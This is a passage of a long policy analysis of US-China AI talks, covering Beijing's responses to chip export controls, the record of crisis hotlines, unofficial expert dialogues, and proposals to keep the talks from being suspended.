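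That reasoning applies more strongly to summits and trade talks than to the AI dialogue, because the negotiators kept export controls out of the AI discussion in September.

Some of the pattern may arise because each Chinese ministry responds with the tools it has. The commerce ministry usually leads the response to American chip rules, and its tools are export licences, trade investigations and company blacklists. The foreign ministry leads on Taiwan, and one of its main tools is diplomatic contact. For a very serious protest, however, the leadership would decide and could use any of these tools.

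### China's own controls on AI technology

In October 2026 Beijing began preparing to respond with export controls on AI itself. The commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

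Under the draft, a company would need permission to install a restricted Chinese model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* from ChinaTalk.

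The proposal came a month before the remote-access rule, so it was not a response to that rule. A few days after the proposal, Beijing protested against an American order telling federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The two governments had agreed to a regular AI dialogue less than a month earlier, and neither step seems to have led the other side to cancel it.

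Once the list is final, Beijing could answer a chip rule by refusing licences for Chinese AI technology. This would be a more fitting reply than cutting off antimony, but a weaker one, because many American companies that use Chinese AI download open models, which the draft largely does not cover. Refusing licences would also hurt Chinese companies trying to sell abroad. The controls would probably work better as something to trade in negotiations than as a punishment.

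They could also give the AI dialogue more to discuss. If both governments restrict the spread of some AI technology on safety grounds, their officials could compare which abilities they consider too dangerous to export. The two policies are moving in opposite directions on models. Just after Beijing proposed a control on exporting AI models, the American rule of November formally abolished the one that Biden's officials had created in January 2025.

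### What the absence of suspensions may hide

Chip controls could damage the AI talks even if Beijing never announces a halt. The dispute over the controls probably contributed to the lapse in talks after the Geneva meeting, though other causes mattered more.

Some Chinese experts openly link chip controls to the AI talks. Fudan University's analysis calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. On that view, an American official who restricts chips in November has partly failed the test before the next meeting begins. China could respond without cancelling the meeting, by sending more junior officials or sticking to prepared statements.

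The controls also give Chinese officials a reason to say less in the talks. A frank discussion of how to test an advanced model might reveal how much computing power a Chinese company had used, and where. That information was mostly a commercial secret before November 2026, but now it could help the Commerce Department identify which overseas data centres to investigate. Nobody has reported this happening, but a sensible delegation would worry about it.

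The missed AI exchange of November 2026 is the most likely example of this kind of harm. When the rule appeared, more than half the month had passed and the governments had still not announced a date, so planning already seems to have been behind schedule. The rule may have delayed the meeting further, but the public record does not show that Chinese officials turned down a date after 16 November.

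Frequent summits could also explain Beijing's restraint better than anything about chips. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Each meeting gives Beijing something to lose by retaliating. Summits also took place within six weeks after the October 2022 and October 2023 export controls, so those cases do not show how Beijing would respond with no summit ahead.

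The rules of December 2024 to May 2025 are a better test of whether Beijing suspends talks over export controls, because no leaders' meeting was close. Beijing did not suspend talks then either. In the first two cases, though, Biden was about to leave office, so Beijing had little to gain by refusing to see his officials. That leaves only May 2025, which is weak evidence on its own. Beijing met American negotiators in London within four weeks of the warning about Huawei's chips. It had no summit to protect, but it did have a new tariff truce, which was a strong reason to keep talking.

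Beijing's restraint of late 2026 will probably be harder to sustain in January. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip rule and the unfinished tariff deal to strain the truce. Greer expects to finish an investigation into Chinese manufacturing overcapacity by the end of the year, and it could lead to new tariffs. The truce expires on 10 January and the suspension of the minerals ban on 27 January, both probably before Washington has decided how strictly to treat the data centres that already serve Chinese companies. The two presidents will have met in Miami by then. If Washington tightens the chip rule further, Beijing can restore the minerals ban by letting the suspension lapse, and so retaliate without disrupting the AI dialogue.

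## What stays open when official talks stop

If Beijing suspended the AI talks, the two governments would still have emergency phone lines, and Chinese and American experts could still meet unofficially. Chinese officials have often left those lines unanswered when relations were at their worst. The experts have stayed in touch much more reliably, but they cannot speak for their governments.

### The record of the crisis lines

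The presidents have had a secure telephone line since 1998, and in 2008 the two militaries agreed to set up a defence telephone link. Each side must request a call on the defence link at least 48 hours ahead and reply to a request within 24 hours, according to International Crisis Group. In *Seatbelts for Speeders*, Freeman and McFarland (2026) find that Beijing often negotiates such arrangements after a crisis but rarely uses them during one. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) gathers accounts from Americans who worked with the lines.

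| Date | What had happened | What became of the American call | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1998 | India tested nuclear weapons | President Clinton reached President Jiang Zemin and asked him to help dissuade Pakistan from testing | International Crisis Group |
| May 1999 | American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade | Jiang took a call a week later, and Clinton apologised | International Crisis Group |
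| April 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided | Embassy calls went largely unanswered for 12 hours | International Crisis Group |
| March 2009 | Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship | The phone "just rang"; officials talked some 24 hours later | Fortune |
| Autumn 2020 | Beijing feared an American attack in the South China Sea | Pentagon officials got through and said none was planned | International Crisis Group |
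| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | The defence secretary and the top US officer could not reach their counterparts | Freeman and McFarland |
| February 2023 | An American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declined the call | Fortune |

The calls of 1998 and 2020 worked. In 1998 Clinton was asking for help with someone else's crisis. In 2020 Beijing believed that Trump might attack Chinese outposts before the US election and badly wanted to know whether he would. Chinese officials told the Americans that the information was extremely important. In the other five cases Beijing blamed Washington for what had happened and answered late or not at all.

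The table makes the lines look less reliable than they are, because successful calls get little coverage. The Pentagon reported 18 high-level calls on the defence link from 2017 to 2020. Chinese experts told International Crisis Group that Beijing would answer in a "real crisis", and the 2020 calls give that some support.

### The aircraft collision of 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea, and the Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing at a military airfield on Hainan island, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. Joseph Prueher, then the US ambassador, told The Wire China (2026) that China's foreign ministry was not taking the embassy's calls on the day of the collision. The ministry summoned him at about nine that evening and demanded an apology and reparations.

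Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, heard an explanation from Chinese participants at a seminar in Beijing some years later. Officials had received five reports from Hainan, no two of which agreed, and had not worked out what to do. Nobody in the Chinese system has the authority to talk without instructions from the top.

Some Chinese scholars describe the silence as deliberate. Wang Xue of Nanjing University, quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, writes that China refuses and delays calls to show resolve and apply pressure. The Jamestown article advises reading an unanswered call as a sign that Chinese leaders see no immediate threat of escalation. That would be a dangerous assumption for an American commander because, if Blair's account is right, an unanswered call can also mean that five offices are still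 arguing about the facts.

### Two refusals in 2023

The US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and Wei declined. Five days later, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Tan Kefei, said Washington had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue, according to The Washington Times (2023). Beijing had time to prepare that answer, so the refusal was not the result of confusion. Refusing carried little risk because the balloon was already in the sea and neither side expected a battle.

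Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defence, told senators that China opened and closed such lines to show pleasure or displeasure. David Sedney, who had negotiated the defence link for the Pentagon, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. When the Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff said they would check with their leaders, and then nothing happened.

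The refusal at the end of May 2023 concerned a meeting, not an emergency call. Li Shangfu, the new Chinese defence minister, turned down an invitation to talk with Austin at a security conference they were both attending in Singapore in early June. Washington had sanctioned Li in 2018 for his part in buying Russian weapons. The sanctions did not prevent a meeting, but meeting Austin while they were in force would have humiliated Li. China's foreign ministry told Washington to "immediately correct its mistaken actions", according to the South China Morning Post's *China says US must ‘correct its mistaken actions’*. The newspaper also reported, in *Chinese, US defence chiefs are in Singapore for Shangri-La Dialogue*, that Chinese officers in Singapore confirmed the sanctions were a reason for the refusal.

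Li and Austin shook hands at dinner and then criticised each other's governments in their speeches. Washington kept its sanctions on Li. Beijing dismissed him that October, and Austin met Li's successor in Singapore the following May. The same difficulty could arise with an AI contact who worked for a Chinese institute or company that Washington had blacklisted.

### Seatbelts for speeders

Beijing objects to hotlines because American ships and aircraft can take more risks near China if a collision is easier to contain. Freeman and McFarland sum this up as "seatbelts for speeders", and Brands gave much the same reason for Beijing's dislike of military talks. According to Asia Times, Chinese participants in unofficial talks tell Americans directly that Washington cannot create crises and then ask China to help manage them.

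Chinese scholars also doubt that the Cold War is a good model. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China, unlike the Soviet Union, is not a military equal of the United States, so it would be too risky for China to be as open as the Soviets were. Others point out that a hotline does nothing to resolve the underlying dispute.

The United States argues that neither side wants an accidental war and that a quick conversation is the easiest way to prevent one. Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times. "Dialogue is not a reward. It is a necessity," Austin said in Singapore, according to USIP's *Three Takeaways on U.S.-China Relations After the Shangri-La Summit*. But not all American specialists want more hotlines. Pacific Forum's *Another “hotline” with China isn’t the answer* warned in 2022 that a new one would create false hope.

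The aftermath of the 2001 collision counts against the Chinese view. Blair says the United States paused its reconnaissance flights for a couple of months and then resumed them with fighters close by, so Beijing's silence did not end the flights. Encounters became safer, but Blair credits better discipline among Chinese pilots, whose government had been alarmed to find that a junior officer could cause such a crisis. One case cannot settle whether American commanders would take more risks if they trusted the hotline.

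The Chinese argument is weaker still for most AI incidents. American companies release models to make money, and they are very unlikely to take more risks just because the Treasury could call Beijing afterwards. The argument is stronger when governments use AI to break into computers. If Chinese officials found American software in a Chinese power company's computers, they might well suspect that a message calling it an accident was a cover story.

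### What an AI incident line would need

Whoever answers a hotline has to understand the message and already have permission to reply. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the only Chinese military hotline that works immediately connects Chinese and Indian officers at flashpoints on their disputed border. These officers command brigades and battalions, know the ground and deal mostly with one kind of problem. An AI hotline modeled on this one would connect named specialists, such as the people who run each country's computer emergency team, with deputies for nights and holidays. Bessent and He Lifeng could talk once someone knew the facts.

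The contacts should also know each other before anything goes wrong. Well before the 2001 collision, Prueher had tea with two men who were close to Jiang. When he later suspected that the foreign ministry was not passing on his messages accurately, he sent messages through the two men.

The AI line should cover only a short list of incidents. Chinese leaders have to approve what their officials tell foreigners, and for this line they would have to approve messages in advance. They are more likely to do that for a few specific events than for anything "serious". The list could include a model running outside its developer's control on computers in the other country, or criminals stealing a model capable of attacking hospitals and power grids. Suspected spying, military encounters and breaches of export controls should go through other channels, because a message about any of these is an accusation.

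The 2020 calls suggest that Beijing listens to useful warnings. By Bessent's account, each government is to report on its own country's models, so most messages would give the other side a warning it could use. Such warnings may be harder to send than to answer. International Crisis Group found that Chinese officials may see making the first call as accepting responsibility, and an official who reported a runaway Chinese model would also be giving a rival embarrassing news.

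Sending a message should therefore not count as a concession. Prueher lost two days in 2001 arguing about who had hit whom, until he and Secretary of State Colin Powell decided to drop the question and call it a collision. The crew came home after he signed a letter that said "sorry" about the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing, but not about the collision. For an AI line, the two governments could agree on a standard form before any incident, stating that the sender of a report is not admitting fault and that acknowledging the report does not mean accepting its claims.

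A crisis line for AI would work better by text than by voice. Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks whom Freeman and McFarland cite, proposes a text line on which the receiving side can acknowledge a message without formally replying, which a junior official could do within minutes. A 48-hour wait, as on the defence link, would be useless against software that can copy itself to another country in seconds.

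Tests matter too, but Sedney's experience shows that answering a test call proves only that the phone works. In a more useful test, one side would report an invented incident at an unannounced hour and measure how long the other took to confirm receipt and to give a first technical answer. If one side began to miss tests, the other would know before an emergency that the line had become unreliable.

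None of this would prevent Xi from ordering officials to stay silent. Beijing left the defence telephone link off its list of suspended channels in August 2022, but American calls still failed that month. An AI line would probably have a better chance of working if both governments kept its use quiet, because ignoring a message the public doesn't know about would do little as a public protest.

### The unofficial dialogues on AI

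At least four series of unofficial talks bring Chinese and American experts together on AI. The Brookings Institution runs the oldest with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), and it has had 14 rounds, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), which has close ties to China's foreign ministry, runs another with Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary. CPIFA's notices on the second meeting (2024) and the third (2025) name participants but give no conclusions. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) comes from a broader series that also covers chips and telecommunications.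 The International Dialogues on AI Safety gather scientists from several countries.

| Series | Who takes part | Meetings | What it publishes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings and CISS | Security scholars, former officials, retired officers | 14 rounds from October 2019 to February 2026 | Glossaries and project reports | Xiao and colleagues |
| CPIFA with Mundie and Summers | Former senior officials, academics, people from companies | Second in August 2024, third in February 2025, both by video | Short notices | CPIFA |
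| National Committee and the China-U.S. Green Fund | Former officials, trade associations, companies, think tanks | About once a year; eighth in October 2025 | Joint recommendations | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Leading AI scientists and governance experts | Four from October 2023 to July 2025 | Public statements | The group's statements |

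The Brookings and CISS teams found early on that they used words differently. CISS proposed 64 terms for a glossary and Brookings 42, and by February 2023 they had joint interpretations of 25, according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). Two years later, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), they exchanged 20 terms for AI risks, and each side wrote its own definitions of nine.

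The National Committee's participants pointed out that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Americans might report a malfunctioning model as a safety incident and a stolen one as a security incident, but a Chinese official could read the same word in both reports. Governments that want to define an AI incident will have to deal with this ambiguity.

The teams also worked through emergency scenarios at their thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, according to CISS's account (2025). One was about threats from non-state actors and another was about AI systems that behave inconsistently. Officials could use such scenarios to test the incident line.

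The scientists' dialogue has produced the most specific proposals about what AI should never do. The statement from its March 2024 meeting in Beijing, signed by the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, among others, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Neither government has adopted this rule.

### Whether the experts keep meeting

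On 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry halted nuclear arms control talks in protest over Taiwan. Three weeks later, on 7 August, CPIFA held its second AI meeting with the Mundie and Summers group. Wang Chao, CPIFA's president, led the Chinese side, and Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, took part. Beijing could easily have cancelled this meeting if it had wanted to extend its protest to unofficial talks on AI.

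The video call was not a hard test, because it took little effort and Beijing had not halted the official AI talks. Later that month, Beijing promised another round of those talks. The National Committee's meeting in Washington that October was a harder test. Ten Chinese delegates took part, including a serving official of the Beijing city government, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2024).

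Later meetings also went ahead despite new disputes. The National Committee's group met in Beijing in late October 2025, less than three weeks after China's rare earth controls led Trump to threaten a 100% tariff. Brookings and CISS met in Munich in February 2026, two months after Washington announced its largest ever arms package for Taiwan. More than 40 people attended, according to CISS (2026), compared with more than 30 in Dubai.

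The two teams were also working on their glossary by February 2023, when Beijing was refusing Austin's call and had cut most military talks. Unofficial AI talks have therefore continued through disputes over Taiwan, chips and the balloon. But China has not yet suspended the official AI talks, and doing so would make it politically harder for Chinese experts to attend the unofficial ones.

### What unofficial talks cannot do

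Beijing could stop the unofficial talks without announcing it. Chinese professors and retired officers generally need permission to travel to such meetings, and a university can refuse it without giving a reason. Washington can do much the same by denying visas. The National Committee's 2025 agreement includes a request that Washington ease conference visas for Chinese scholars of chips and AI and avoid "unjustified visa denials". Brookings and CISS partly avoid the problem by meeting in third countries or online, as the head of the American delegation explained at Brookings (2025).

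The United States has also lost some of the institutions that hosted unofficial talks. Freeman and McFarland write that the closure of the congressionally funded US Institute of Peace and deep cuts at the Wilson Center, another Washington institution, have weakened these contacts. Both used to work at the institute and so had a personal stake in it, but private groups would struggle to replace its access to officials.

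The choice of participants limits what each side can learn from unofficial talks. China-US Focus notes that most participants in unofficial AI talks work on foreign policy or military affairs, and few are technical or industry experts. CISS named 17 members of the Chinese team in 2024 and listed only one as running a technical laboratory. It added that "a few important team members" preferred not to be identified, so outsiders cannot judge how close the team is to the government.

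People who think dialogue is pointless rarely attend a week of talks in Munich, so the experts who do may agree more easily than their governments would, as Kimmel's survey also suggested.

It is also doubtful how much of the experts' work reaches the people who decide. The Brookings and CISS experts had held nine rounds of unofficial talks over four and a half years by the time officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Yet Ryan Hass of Brookings, who takes part in the dialogue, calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast, because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Either the experts' work did not reach the officials preparing the meeting, or it was not what they needed.

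The best evidence that messages can get through comes from the 2020 scare. Unofficial contacts helped to tell the Pentagon how worried Beijing was about an American attack, according to Freeman and McFarland. American officials then used the defence link to reassure their Chinese counterparts that no attack was coming, which the unofficial experts could not have done credibly.

### From an unofficial meeting to an official text

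Human control of nuclear weapons is the easiest idea to trace between unofficial and official talks. In April 2024 Brookings wrote that participants in its dialogue with CISS agreed that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed much the same thing. The experts then used what the presidents had agreed as the basis for discussing AI and nuclear weapons in Dubai.

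The timing is consistent with the experts having influenced the Lima statement, but they did not invent the idea. The Pentagon had already committed in 2022 to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on using nuclear weapons. Sullivan says officials spent more than a year working towards the Lima statement, so they were probably discussing it before Brookings published anything. The unofficial talks may have helped by showing Washington that Chinese specialists had no objection in principle, at a time when Chinese diplomats were slow to agree.

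The incident line has a similar history. Before Trump's visit in May 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, urged the two countries to strengthen communication about "major AI incidents" in an essay included in Xiao and colleagues' report. Paul Triolo, an American analyst who joined the National Committee's 2024 delegation, argued that official talks could set up a crisis management mechanism. MacCarthy and Schonander thought the next phase of talks could not deliver one. In September Bessent proposed an incident line, and Beijing agreed.

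Xiao and Triolo may have made the idea of a hotline familiar in both capitals. But a hotline is the first thing most officials think of when two rivals acquire a dangerous technology, and Bessent's staff could easily have thought of it themselves. The unofficial groups also make so many recommendations that some are bound to resemble later policy. The National Committee's 2025 agreement called for official talks on comparable ways of testing AI, which Bessent proposed a year later. It also called for both governments to promise not to attack each other's AI data centres, which neither has done.

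## Proposals for making AI talks harder to cut off

Most people who write about the US-China AI talks focus on making them useful, and few ask how to stop Beijing from suspending them, but their proposals still affect that risk. A proposal can lower it by reducing what Beijing gains from a suspension or by increasing what Beijing loses, though some proposals improve one of these and worsen the other.

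### A narrow technical agenda

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment wants the two governments to start by discussing how to test AI models for extreme risks. Singer compares this with crash-testing cars, but says AI is harder to test because developers keep updating models after release and users keep finding new abilities. Officials could compare ways of organising a "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the weakness, without revealing the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or sharing specialised biological knowledge. Singer also wants Washington to work closely with AI companies so that nobody gives away secrets by accident.

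Kyle Chan of Brookings would start even smaller, with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). At the same event, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was the wrong model for AI and suggested working on standards and guidelines. Beijing is suspicious of arms control, so avoiding that model might also make it less suspicious of the talks.

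A meeting about test methods gives the delegations less to quarrel over than they had in Geneva, and fairly few people would notice if one side cancelled it in protest. But each government has to leave out subjects it cares about. Beijing wants to discuss chips, and many Americans want to discuss military AI. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argued for a broader agenda that included the speed at which companies develop the most advanced models. Even narrow technical work could help a rival, though *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger depends on the area.

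The best argument against relying on a narrow agenda is what happened in August 2022, when Beijing cut off highly technical talks on avoiding collisions at sea because Nancy Pelosi had gone to Taiwan. A narrow agenda can prevent a quarrel between the delegations, but it does little to protect the talks from a dispute that starts elsewhere. Choosing the least sensitive subjects wouldn't help much either. Xiao suggests that protecting children and preparing for AI's effects on jobs may be the easiest places to show goodwill, but neither government would lose much if talks on those subjects stopped.

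### AI safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie, doubts that the two governments can agree on binding limits for now. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own models safer out of self-interest, whatever the other did, and officials would meet to compare methods. They would share techniques that improve a model's safety much more than its abilities. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he writes, Washington would probably want even its adversaries to use it. The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can measure safety that precisely.

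Sheehan does not expect American officials to trust Chinese ones. But when an official claims to take a risk seriously, a detailed conversation often shows whether anyone has worked out how to test for it. Americans would learn how well China understands the problem, which would help them predict what it will do.

This approach would make a suspension less harmful, though not necessarily less likely. American developers would keep testing their models if Beijing cancelled a meeting, so the cancellation would put little pressure on Washington. The two sides could still make some comparisons through published work. China's rules on registering and testing models are public, and Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

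Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough if AI becomes more dangerous. It also depends on each government acting at home, and Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails.

Another problem is that the two sides can easily neglect talks that neither would miss, as happened after Geneva. Sheehan also warns that leaders with no information about the other side's safeguards will assume it is racing ahead recklessly. A suspension over Taiwan would cut off that information just when they were most inclined to assume the worst.

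### Technical agencies in charge

American officials who blamed China's diplomats for the failure at Geneva would like to deal with technical agencies instead. Xiao recommends emergency contact points between the relevant agencies, which could grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. Daniel Castro argues, in a summary by the American technology policy think tank ITIF (2025), that the two countries can do joint research, report incidents and run red-team tests without having the same laws. Engineers with a shared practical problem have a reason to keep talking, and their agencies do not normally deliver diplomatic protests.

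In China Daily, Castro cites the work that American and Soviet scientists did together on nuclear materials and reactor safety while their governments were rivals. But the best-known laboratory programme for securing nuclear material began in 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and Washington paid for much of the work in Russia. Although that cooperation had produced twenty years of useful technical work, Moscow ended most of it at the end of 2014, as relations collapsed over Ukraine.

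China's technical agencies could not keep a channel open on their own either. In 2022 the foreign ministry announced the suspension of work handled by the police and the armed forces. Chan says official talks need a "green light from the top" in Beijing, and whoever gives that permission can withdraw it. Putting technical agencies in charge also has a drawback, which Xiao calls the "expertise-authority gap". The people who understand advanced AI mostly work in companies and universities, and they cannot commit a government.

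The main US body for testing AI models is part of the Commerce Department, as is the bureau that enforces chip export controls. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) discusses the testing body under its former name, the AI Safety Institute. Having that body lead the American delegation would be awkward, because Chinese officials would be discussing safety with the department that administers the rules they most resent.

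### Fixed dates and working groups

Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly. According to China Daily, Sheehan said in October 2026 that a good result of the November exchange would be to turn the talks into a "structured ongoing dialogue".

Setting meeting dates in advance mainly protects against a lapse like the one after August 2024, because a government would have to cancel a meeting rather than just fail to arrange one. A working group would also give junior officials a reason to stay in touch between sessions. Both measures would require little beyond staff time and more meetings.

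Setting a date would do much less to prevent a deliberate suspension, and it can even give Beijing something to cancel, as the arms control consultations of early 2010 did. Naming a month also did not ensure that the AI exchange took place in November 2026.

Frequent sessions would also make it harder for Washington to meet Xiao's request for no new restrictions just before a dialogue. With four sessions a year and a one-month pause before each, Washington would have to avoid new restrictions for a third of the year, and for longer if it also paused before summits and trade rounds.

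A better rule might be to move a cancelled session automatically to the following month. Beijing could still refuse to meet, but it would have to cancel again every month, and the talks could resume without either president having to negotiate a restart.

### Summits and the trade truce

The two governments have already tied AI to their trade talks and to diplomacy between their presidents. This probably offers the most protection against a suspension aimed only at AI, because Beijing has been reluctant to give up trade talks in recent disputes, though few analysts seem to recommend it as a safeguard. Cautious Chinese ministries can also take the presidents' support as permission to take part.

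The drawback is that a collapse of the trade truce could also end the AI session. Threatening to cancel a summit also gives Beijing leverage. When Chinese officials threatened in September to cancel Xi's visit over arms for Taiwan, Trump was keen to have diplomatic achievements to show before the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times. A threat to cancel an obscure meeting of AI specialists would have put much less pressure on him.

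The strongest objection is that Washington might preserve the AI talks by making concessions, including on Taiwan. The more a president wants a meeting, the more reason he has to delay an arms sale or a chip rule to protect it.

### International bodies

Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Singer thinks some protections, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, will eventually have to be worldwide, but that the United States and China must first lay the foundation.

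Beijing would find it harder to cut off work in a large international organisation as a protest against Washington, because walking out would also offend other countries and leave decisions to them. American and Chinese officials can talk informally at the organisation's meetings, much as the two countries' climate envoys did in November 2022.

But large organisations are slow, and no government wants to tell dozens of others exactly how a model broke into a power company's computers. There is also no body that both governments trust. By early 2025 Washington was building an international network of AI safety institutes, and China was not a founding member. China has since launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xiao says some people in Washington see the organisation as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on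 chips and AI supply chains. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames America's aggressive approach to China for disrupting progress towards a global safety framework. Beijing has also made such a framework harder to achieve by backing an organisation that Washington was unlikely to join.

The White House's opposition to global AI governance rules out most of this for now. Technical standards may be an exception. American and Chinese engineers already work on international AI standards, and they could discuss how to describe a test or classify a failure without asking either president to accept a new authority.

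### Chips for safety

Under the most controversial proposal, Washington would ease its chip export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures in return. Singer says the United States should reject such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. Nobody seems to have published detailed terms, but several writers have argued for parts of the idea. In *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby calls the AI race a dead heat. He says Chinese companies have sidestepped the chip bans by renting computing power abroad, and that Washington should work with Beijing on safety. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) urge Trump to make an "AI deal" with China because unchecked competition could endanger both countries.

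Chinese analysts already see chip controls as part of AI safety. Washington defends the controls partly on safety grounds, so it can hardly tell Chinese officials that the two are unrelated. Beijing has accused Washington of using a "Cold War playbook" to hold back Chinese AI, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). A column in Jewish World Review describes the challenge as persuading Chinese officials that AI safety "is not another name for holding China back". Easing some controls would do more to persuade them of that than another assurance.

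Washington has also traded export controls for other things. In the Busan truce it suspended the affiliates rule, which had affected nearly 20,000 Chinese companies, according to Caixin Global (2025). The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* (2025) recounts that the day before the Busan meeting, Trump said he would talk to Xi about selling China Nvidia's B30A chip, which is more powerful than the H20. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why Washington will relax national security controls to get magnets but not to prevent an AI disaster.

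The proposal would also give Beijing a strong reason not to suspend the talks over disputes such as an arms sale, because its chip supply would depend on continued cooperation.

American analysts have several good reasons to reject the deal anyway. Sheehan argues that safety requires sustained effort from people who want it, and that a "half-hearted concession" to another country would not work. He thinks Washington should walk away if Chinese officials only want concessions on chips. He may exaggerate, since governments often carry out obligations they accepted reluctantly. But it is much easier to check whether a reluctant government has stopped exporting something than whether it is testing a model carefully.

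The bargain would also be harder for Washington to reverse than for Beijing. Washington can't get a chip back once Nvidia has delivered it, and the buyer can use it for years. China could abandon a safety promise in a day, or keep it on paper while doing less. The extra chips would help Chinese developers build more capable models, which could increase the danger the deal was supposed to reduce.

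Payment could also distort China's incentives. The number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI published each month rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to the Jewish World Review column, which cites the research group Concordia AI. So China is already doing some of this work. If Washington started paying for it, Chinese officials would have a reason to hold back the next improvement until they were offered something.

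*In China Truce on Tariffs and Rare Earths* quotes Christopher Padilla, a former US export control official, who objected that export controls had become "a tradable item" in the Busan truce and that Washington had thrown away decades of precedent. His objection also applies to AI talks. But the article also quotes analysts who thought China's control of minerals had left Washington little choice. AI safety gives Beijing no comparable leverage, so American officials can more easily refuse to trade export controls for talks.

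The deal also would not reliably protect the talks, because it would make AI safety depend on chip policy, which Washington changes often. Beijing could call any new chip rule a breach of the bargain, and Congress could demand that the controls return after any doubtful Chinese test.

Rented computing power would be safer to trade than chips. Washington could let a Chinese company use a set amount in a data centre that American officials could monitor, on condition that the company tested its models in an agreed way. If the company stopped testing, Washington could end the arrangement, which would avoid much of the problem that chips cannot be taken back once they are sold. But Beijing would probably dislike its leading developers training models where American officials could watch them or switch off their computers, and Congress might dislike the arrangement just as much.

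### Whether talks give Beijing leverage

Some American sceptics think the talks can weaken US policy. Once officials have arranged a meeting, they have a reason to oppose anything that might upset it, so Beijing can benefit without making a threat.

The evidence for this is fairly strong for summits and trade talks. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Washington had paused curbs on technology exports to avoid disrupting trade talks and to help Trump get a meeting with Xi. The Commerce Department's export control bureau had been told for months to avoid tough moves, according to Reuters' *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says* (2025), though Reuters could not immediately verify this. Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the administration shelved several more measures before Trump's visit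 to Beijing, including restrictions on selling Chinese hardware for American data centres.

Taiwan's $14 billion arms package may be another case. American hawks wanted Trump to approve it before Xi's September visit, according to The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal* (2026), while other observers thought he would miscalculate by using it to pressure Beijing. The day after Trump and Xi met, a retired US admiral urged Washington to go ahead, according to Focus Taiwan's *Retired U.S. admiral urges Taiwan arms sales after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). But analysts in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought Washington might hold off because more summits were due. Frequent summits could keep giving Washington a reason to delay.

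Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence specialist, gives a less political explanation in ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026). He says American manufacturers cannot produce enough missiles quickly, partly because US forces need the same ones for the war with Iran. This explains slow deliveries better than it explains why the White House has not notified Congress, which it can do years before the weapons arrive.

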